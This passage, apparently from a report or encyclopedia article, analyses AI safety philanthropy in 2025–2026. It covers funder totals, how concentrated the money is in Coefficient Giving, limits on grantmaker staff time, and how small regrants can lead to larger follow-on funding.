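Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, estimates what 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. (Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons are groups that advise several donors, and AISTOF is a fund for urgent projects.)

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
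| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AISTOF | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five others, including Manifund | $17 million | $53 million |

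On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Its 2026 share would be 62% without the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November. The totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and they leave out what governments and AI companies spend directly. They are still accurate enough to show that one organisation handles more than half of the philanthropic money.

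The bulletin's $409 million for 2025 differs from Oehlsen's $351 million because the two cover different programmes. Manifund added up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, $324 million from one devoted to AI and $85 million from one for catastrophic risks in general. Oehlsen counted only technical safety, security and field-building, but may have included grants missing from the public list. That list also omits grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman. Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 was between 67% and 72%, whether its total is taken as $324 million, $351 million or $409 million.

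The $1 billion for 2026 measures commitments, and some of that money will be spent in later years. Coefficient Giving directed a similar sum in 2025, but across all its causes, including global health and farm animals.

Grant sizes differ even more than the totals. According to the bulletin, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began large-scale grantmaking in 2026, had made 1,276 grants by November, worth $9.15 million in total. Resolution's grant is 17 times that amount. Coefficient Giving's public grants for the first ten months of 2026 average about $3.3 million, or $5.8 million with the three missing grants included.

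By a common measure of concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), the 13 funders' money is as concentrated as if it came equally from three funders. In 2025 it was even more concentrated, equivalent to fewer than two equal funders. Some of these funders also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who with Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and has offered Lightcone Commons about $5 million.

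These channels still add some variety of judgement because different people assess the projects, though the groups overlap. Lightcone Commons' 15 evaluators include two former managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, the head of its successor, and Richard Ngo, who is also a Manifund regrantor.

Donors' fortunes may also rise and fall together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz and other large donors are heavily exposed to AI. One commenter put the chance at 10% or more. If that happened, a field that depends on so few donors would have to cut many projects at once, even if it had spread its grants well among research directions.

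### Too few grantmakers

Large grants are much easier to explain by limited staff time than by any theory of returns. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient Giving staff on AI grant teams. To give away $1 billion a year, each would have to give away about $23 million. If they made 232 grants, as they did in 2025, the average grant would have to be $4.3 million. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average of $37,000, they would need to make about 27,000 grants a year, which would take some 245 full-time people at two days of work per grant.

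Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When the organisation hires one person fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. It regularly hires fewer people per round than it planned.

A commenter who had helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants found this puzzling. The fund hires people temporarily, who investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same work if this kind of grantmaking is easy, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm if it is hard.

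Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money. Its extra spending might be useful, but not useful enough to fund, or it might be looking for other funders to reduce its dependence on Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's staff might also have funded it recently or not had time to look at it again. New staff would spend most of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than answering applications.

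This reply explains the shortage, but the shortage can't be the whole reason for large grants. If Coefficient Giving cared only about saving staff time, it would concentrate on renewals. Instead, it has moved towards creating new organisations, which takes the most staff time per dollar, because it believes some missing projects are worth much more than another good application.

Funders with few staff can still make small grants. BlueDot gives up to $20,000 based on a 15-minute application and decides in five days on average. Manifund has the equivalent of about two full-time staff and leaves most of the judgement to others. A shortage of grantmakers only forces a funder to make large grants if it wants its own specialists to investigate every grant.

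Good projects may be scarce as well. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), agreed that having too few grantmakers had held the organisation back, but added that a search for missed opportunities had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. EA Funds thinks the greatest shortage is now of organisations and founders to start them. The departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund doubts that more hours of evaluation would help most, and puts more weight on noticing important ideas that others underrate.

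Coefficient Giving probably makes hundreds of grants a year rather than thousands because its staff have limited time. The argument for giving Resolution $160 million depends instead on returns to scale, the claim that a large team with plenty of computing power can do research that scattered small groups can't. If that claim is wrong, hiring more grantmakers won't make the grant a good one.

### Small grants first, large ones later

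The small funders and the large one could work as stages of a single system. BlueDot's smallest grants are $100, and its seed grants run from $20,000 to $200,000. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, starts at the top of that range, offering $200,000 to $2 million in its first stage, $2 million to $20 million in its second, and $20 million to $200 million or more in its third.

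Some projects have reached this stage. Timaeus received $143,000 in regrants in 2023, and three years later part of its team was running Resolution. ChinaTalk, a media outlet that covers Chinese technology, had a budget of $35,000 a year when Manifund's regrantors gave it $38,000, its first outside funding. It now has five full-time staff and support from Coefficient Giving.

Other projects were funded differently. Manifund's regrantors supported Apollo Research only after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it $2 million. Tsimerman received $10 million without smaller grants first, on the strength of a career in mathematics. Resolution itself owes at least as much to the government institute that employed Irving as to the regrants. Small grants are therefore one way of finding people who later deserve large ones, and they probably matter most for people without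 an established reputation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants in two stages. The first is regranting on a larger scale than Manifund's. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants, and a project that receives one is guaranteed a place in the next full round. More than 95% of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds had already received a quick grant.

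The first stage gets little of the money. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together expect to give about $23 million in 2026, just over 1% of the bulletin's total. That might be enough, since early projects are cheap, but it depends on what proportion of them grow into large organisations, which nobody has published. Suppose the field needs 20 new organisations a year that can each use $20 million. If one in five projects with a $100,000 grant grows into one, the small funders have to back 100 projects, which costs $10 million. If only one in twenty does, they have to back 400, which costs $40 million.

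Funding in stages also depends on later funders learning what earlier ones found out. Muehlhauser wrote that he was unfamiliar with many of the grantees in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest batch, and another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell that fund why particular groups still had funding gaps. BlueDot offers to introduce its seed grantees to Coefficient Giving and Longview, and Manifund's regrantors often explain their grants publicly. These introductions and explanations make it easier for a larger funder to find promising projects, but its staff still need time to investigate them.
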